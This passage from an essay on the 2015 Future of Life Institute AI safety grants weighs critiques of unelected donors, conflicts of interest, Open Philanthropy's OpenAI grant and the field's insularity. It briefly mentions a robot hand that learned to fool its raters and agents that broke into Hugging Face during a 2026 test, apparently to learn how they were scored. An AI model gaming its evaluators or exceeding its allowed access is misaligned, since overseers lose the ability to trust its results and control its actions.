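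FLI's grants were also broader than Crawford's essay suggests. They paid for work on unemployment, weapons, legal liability and machines that explain their decisions. But none of the 37 projects seems to have been mainly about racial or sexual discrimination, although the priorities document had mentioned inequality by race and gender. Crawford was right that the donors' choice of problems left out people who were already being harmed, but that doesn't mean those people would otherwise have received the money.

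Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Ng similarly said that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the problem of workers losing their jobs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

News coverage gave critics some reason to complain. The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, which fit none of the projects FLI later funded. Tegmark joked to a reporter that people spend 99.9999% of their attention on short-term things. He hadn't measured this, so the figure doesn't show that biased software was getting plenty of attention.

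The best test so far measured public opinion. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more.

This counts against the idea that ordinary people can worry about only one kind of AI risk. It doesn't test Crawford and Calo's claim about researchers, who have limited working hours, or whether politicians neglect one problem after hearing about another. Research on fairness in machine learning and research on AI safety both grew quickly after 2016, so any distraction didn't stop the field Crawford wanted from growing. Fairness research might still have grown faster without the competition.

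### The dispute in 2026

AI Impacts, one of the smaller winners of an FLI grant, later ran the largest survey of AI researchers' views, questioning 2,778 of them in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

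These answers show that concern had become normal in the field, but they are poor evidence of the true probability. Small differences in question wording changed the answers a lot, many of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and Brooks's point about the record of expert predictions applies to these answers too.

Bengio, who had worried about fear-mongering in 2015, chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The report found that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that the systems of the time weren't yet capable enough to cause the worst outcomes. It also covered harms that were already occurring, such as fraud and fake sexual images.

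Brooks remains a sceptic, and argued in 2025 that the humanoid robots then attracting investment would not learn to use their hands well. He may be right, but hands now seem less important to his original argument, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked entirely through computer networks. Those agents fit Russell's description of the danger better than Ng's or Brooks's, since their main aim seems to have been to find out how their test was scored.

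Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a more careful sceptical case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that companies and governments will take decades to adopt AI for important work, which gives people time to find and fix faults. They regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative and would rather make society better at withstanding many kinds of accident. The 2026 break-in counts against their reliance on slow adoption, because the agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them. But people did find the fault and stop the agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

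### Being right about the danger and buying useful research

Ng's comparison with Mars now looks wrong about how soon people would need to worry. That doesn't settle whether FLI's grants were a good use of money in 2015. A donor who was right about the danger could still have paid for useless research, while some research might have made ordinary software more reliable even if the donor was wrong.

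Weak AI systems showed at least some of the failures that worried safety researchers, so researchers could study them early by experiment. Alexander had defended early work largely as philosophy. He thought AI as clever as a dog wouldn't learn to hack its own rewards, so experiments on weak systems would miss the problem. The robot hand that Christiano and his colleagues trained in 2017 was far less clever than a dog, yet it learned to fool its raters. This makes the case for starting in 2015 stronger than Alexander thought, but it favours experiments with neural networks over theory, and FLI's small grants attracted few such experiments.

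The theorists at MIRI had the largest grant for work on superintelligence. MIRI's view of the danger had not changed by January 2024, but it announced that month that it was making public communication and policy its main priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

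## Whether wealthy donors should steer AI safety research

Even a donor who funds useful research on the right problem is making a choice on behalf of other people. Critics of AI safety funding complain that nobody elected the donors, that some of them had investments in AI companies, and that a small circle of funders and researchers decided which questions were worth asking. These complaints need different remedies, since a donor who sold his AI shares would be no more accountable to voters.

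### Power that nobody voted for

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, argues against unelected donors in his 2018 book *Just Giving*. He calls big philanthropy an exercise of power and says it deserves "not gratitude but scrutiny" in the Stanford News article *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy*.

Reich's argument starts with the fact that Americans can deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income, so the government in effect pays part of each gift. In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he imagines two people who each give $1,000 to a food bank. Annie earns $31,000 and pays tax at 15%, so her gift costs her $850. Bill earns $300,000 and pays 39%, so his costs $610. Bill gets a bigger subsidy for the same gift because he is richer. Reich estimates that the deduction cost the federal government more than $50 billion in 2016.

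If Musk deducted his whole $10 million at Bill's rate, taxpayers covered $3.9 million of it. The real figure depends on his income and whether he gave cash or shares. Any deduction he took meant the public helped pay for a research programme it had no say in.

Abolishing the deduction wouldn't satisfy Reich, because a billionaire would still have far more influence than Annie. A company that displeases its customers loses money and a politician who displeases voters loses office, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. Its grantees rarely criticise it, since they hope for another grant. FLI's applicants did complain about small budgets and confusing rules, but to Open Philanthropy, which passed the complaints on. A second funder is useful partly because it gives applicants someone else to complain to.

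Reich nevertheless defends foundations. Nobody can vote them out or drive them out of business, so they can pay for experiments that may take decades and may fail. Politicians need results before the next election, and companies need profits even sooner. If many foundations try different things, the public can later adopt whatever works. His example is Andrew Carnegie, who paid for more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917 on condition that towns contributed too, usually 10% a year. Carnegie's programme ended soon afterwards, but people liked the libraries enough to make their towns take over the full cost.

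Reich adds in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that private money is better protected from politics. The Senate had recently passed a bill to end nearly all National Science Foundation funding for political science.

### How well the defence fits 2015

FLI's grants fit this defence well. Most people thought advanced AI was decades away, academic funders tended to avoid the subject, and a failed project would do little harm. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to know which research would matter, and hoped the competition would support people from a variety of backgrounds. FLI published its awards, and its grants lasted at most three years, far less than the century Reich would allow a foundation.

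The grants do less well on another of his proposals, that outside experts should periodically review a foundation's strategy. FLI's reviewers judged applications, but Musk and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" had already determined what the money was for. Nobody asked the reviewers whether the $10 million would do more good spent on something else.

Reich also expects government to adopt a successful experiment. NSF's programme on safe learning systems is the clearest American example, but it came eight years after FLI's call for proposals, and Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the cost.

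Founding OpenAI is much harder to defend this way. A town that didn't want a Carnegie library could refuse to contribute, but nobody could opt out of the effects of a laboratory trying to build AGI. Reich has in mind experiments that voters can examine and then adopt or reject. If the founders were right about the danger, a failed attempt to build AGI might leave nobody able to reject it. His argument supports donors who fund research on dangerous technology, but I don't think it supports donors who fund building it.

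Reich's answer to people who worry about very large foundations also doesn't apply well to AI safety. He points out that the Gates Foundation gave away about $3 billion a year, which he calls "puny" beside the more than $350 billion that companies and the federal government spent on research and development. In AI safety, however, private donors supplied most of the money available to researchers outside companies.

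The defence also depends on having many funders who back different approaches. By Manifund's rough figures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplied about 72% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. It can back several rival approaches, but researchers pursuing one that its staff consider worthless will have trouble finding money anywhere.

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings replied to Reich in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*. She wants ordinary citizens to share in this kind of experimenting, for instance through government grants awarded by a jury or by lottery. NSF relies on experts, so her proposal differs from what NSF already does, though Reich saw no difference. A jury of citizens couldn't judge a proof about self-modifying software, but it could decide how to divide money between distant dangers and software that already treats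 people unfairly, a choice Musk made alone for his $10 million.

### Donors with money in AI companies

Musk and Tallinn had both invested in DeepMind, but Google bought the company a year before the FLI grants. In 2015, Musk ran Tesla, which was developing driver-assistance software, and he had invested in the AI company Vicarious. He started xAI in 2023. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested.

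There is little sign that these interests influenced the 2015 awards. Tesla could have used FLI's research on verifying cars, but the researchers published their results, so Ford could use them too. The interests matter more now that AI companies are worth so much. An investor in a leading company has a reason to prefer research that makes its next model safe enough to sell over research that might show nobody should build it. He may sincerely believe the first kind is more useful, and nobody, including him, can easily tell how much his shares affect his judgement.

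The OpenAI Foundation has the largest interest of all. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, much of its wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI's business. A 1% fall in a $130 billion holding would cost it $1.3 billion, roughly ten times the value of the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June 2026. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If a grantee found that OpenAI should delay a model, largely the same people would oversee both the research budget and the company's sales.

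### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI about 25 times as large as its contribution to FLI's competition. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. According to its *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

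Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, if there was promising work to do, and careful study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and said its case for the grant depended on it.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI safety would matter most if AI transformed the world within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. It also thought that planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, and that a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be useful in many different futures, while a specific research project might turn out to be irrelevant. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

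The blogger Ben Hoffman was unconvinced, and argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He called the arrangement "mutual validation". He was right that the endorsement had value, especially to safety researchers deciding whether to work at OpenAI. But the money mattered too, since OpenAI spent roughly $32 million in 2017 and $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that.

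People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant, and said that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the announcement.

Disclosure lets readers treat a judgement with more suspicion, but they still have to guess how much more, and the same person still makes the decision. A rival laboratory that read the announcement would have learned that Karnofsky lived with two of OpenAI's researchers, but it had nobody to appeal to. Open Philanthropy did not say that anyone had stepped aside because of these ties.

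A disclosure also covers only the interests that exist when someone writes it. Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky later joined it. Publishing an independent second opinion with the grant would have done more than listing relationships.

The board seat raises a separate problem. In Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin worries about funders' power over the organisations they support. She objects, among other things, to funders who claim seats on their grantees' boards, because the grantee can lose its independence. Reich agreed with her. At OpenAI, the seat could also influence the funder, since a funder that helps govern a laboratory will find it awkward to say publicly that the laboratory is dangerous.

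On the other hand, the board seat gave Open Philanthropy a vote, which most donors don't get. But a vote gives only limited influence. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and in November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, then took him back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Who decides what counts as a good question

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang studied how people in AI safety come to share their beliefs. They examined online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

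Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. She takes a job building language models, and in her spare time she uses the same forums to read papers about making such models safe. Eventually she realises that one community has shaped most of her important decisions, and that its ideas now influence governments too. Money speeds this up, and Ahmed and her colleagues think the FTX Future Fund helped carry the ideas into public debate in 2022.

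The study is good evidence that these activities reinforce each other, though a shared way of thinking can still be correct. It doesn't examine other communities in depth, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, string theory.

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) examines how funders decide by comparing effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety, using published documents and interviews. Funders in global health could estimate the cost of saving a life, but those in AI safety had no such measure and relied much more on their own judgement.

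Karnofsky is their main example. In 2011, he declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, partly because few people who should have known more than he did had endorsed it. By 2016, he had concluded that no academic field specialized in the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He may well have been right, because very few academics had studied the subject. But he had gone from letting outside experts veto a grant to giving them almost no say, and a funder that both decides who the experts are and pays them removes a check on its own mistakes.

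Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more hostile argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies, including effective altruism, transhumanism (the wish to use technology to change the human condition) and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions). Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They say the same ideas motivate both the people building AGI and many of those trying to make it safe, and that talk of safety helps the builders avoid accountability.

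Where an idea came from doesn't show that it is false, and many people worry about AI without holding any of these views. Gebru and Torres have a better argument about testing. Engineers can check a program that reads X-rays against known diagnoses, but nobody can list everything that people might ask a general system to do. They therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. That would be safer if everyone did it, but if companies build general systems anyway, safety researchers who refuse to study them will leave the testing to the companies.

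How AI safety is defined can also affect which projects get funded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. They argue that many people in the field talk as if the field were narrower. On the simple definition, work on biased sentencing software could compete for the same grants as work on superintelligence. A funder may have good reasons to prefer one, but it has to give those reasons instead of saying that the other isn't AI safety.

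The circle of people in AI safety is still small. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* follows the career of Christiano, one of FLI's 2015 winners. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre. His wife is a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith. Some ties were bound to form in a field that employed so few people for so long.

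The danger is that a few people's enthusiasms will spread to the whole field. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, attracted a surge of interest that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called "misguided". He blamed Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. Some language researchers complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. But fashions happen in every science, and this one had limits. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its own work in the area.

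People inside the circle also disagree more than critics suggest. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* reports 17 interviews with specialists, whose opposition to the field's standard views surprised the interviewer. Transformer published this criticism even though it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

### How closed the 2015 grants were

The Future of Life Institute had reasonable answers to the charge of favouring its friends. Most of its first-round reviewers were professors, and most of the winners worked outside the existing safety organisations. About ten of the 37 winners in its published award list had clear ties to those organisations or to effective altruism: Bostrom, Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Fallenstein, Grace, Christiano, Baum, Sotala, Salamon and Steinhardt. They received $2.5 million, or 38% of the itemised total. Excluding the grant for Bostrom's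 policy centre, the share falls to 20%.

The remaining money went to people such as Stefano Ermon of Stanford, who received $250,000 to make the probability calculations of autonomous systems more robust. Some of these winners had helped choose the questions. Russell helped write the research priorities, and Selman and Dietterich went to San Juan. The competition was fairly open to outsiders who accepted the agenda but offered less to people who would have written a different one.

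Few other funders wanted to support AI safety research. One computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might work on it if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and could no longer support so many students. Academic scientists mostly excluded the subject in 2015, and a rich donor was one of the few people who could change that.

### Other ways to pay for the work

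Researchers now have more choice:

| Source of money | Example | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One donor's competition | FLI, 2015 | Seven months from call to first payments | Donor sets the aim; academics help to choose projects | Published awards |
| Government grants | The UK's Alignment Project, 2025 | Opened ten years after FLI's call | Some money comes from AI companies | Ministers answer to Parliament |
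| Company laboratory | OpenAI | Can start work immediately | Company can block publication | Managers, directors and regulators |
| Pooled fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | Regular rounds | Depends on a few donors | Published grants |

Governments are slow to take up new subjects and can drop them when politics changes. Transformer found that American federal agencies still had little interest in alignment research. Britain moved faster, setting up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 that called itself a "start-up inside government". The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, which opened the £15 million Alignment Project in 2025. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the contributors, so even this public programme took company money. But a civil servant who favours a contributor has to answer to a minister, whom members of Parliament can question.

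Company researchers have the best equipment and can study a model before anyone else sees it. They are also much better paid, with the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff about five times what the average doctoral student in computer science receives. But they lack the freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Both spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check the details, but a company has obvious reasons to behave this way.

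A pooled fund should reduce any one donor's power if many donors give similar amounts. With 50 equal donations, losing one donor would cost the fund 2% of its money. But Tallinn and Moskovitz, both investors in Anthropic, financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and losing either would have cost it about half its money. MIRI came closer to a broad pool in 2013, when many smaller donors gave it more than Thiel and Tallinn did together. Such donors already care about the cause, though, so they are no substitute for the public.

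I would like public money to cover more of the cost of safety research. Private donors could fund ideas that governments aren't ready to try, and companies could contribute without choosing the projects. Safety researchers also need access to the strongest models. Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers believe they must join a company to work on such models. Unlike a donor, a government can require companies to give outside researchers access.
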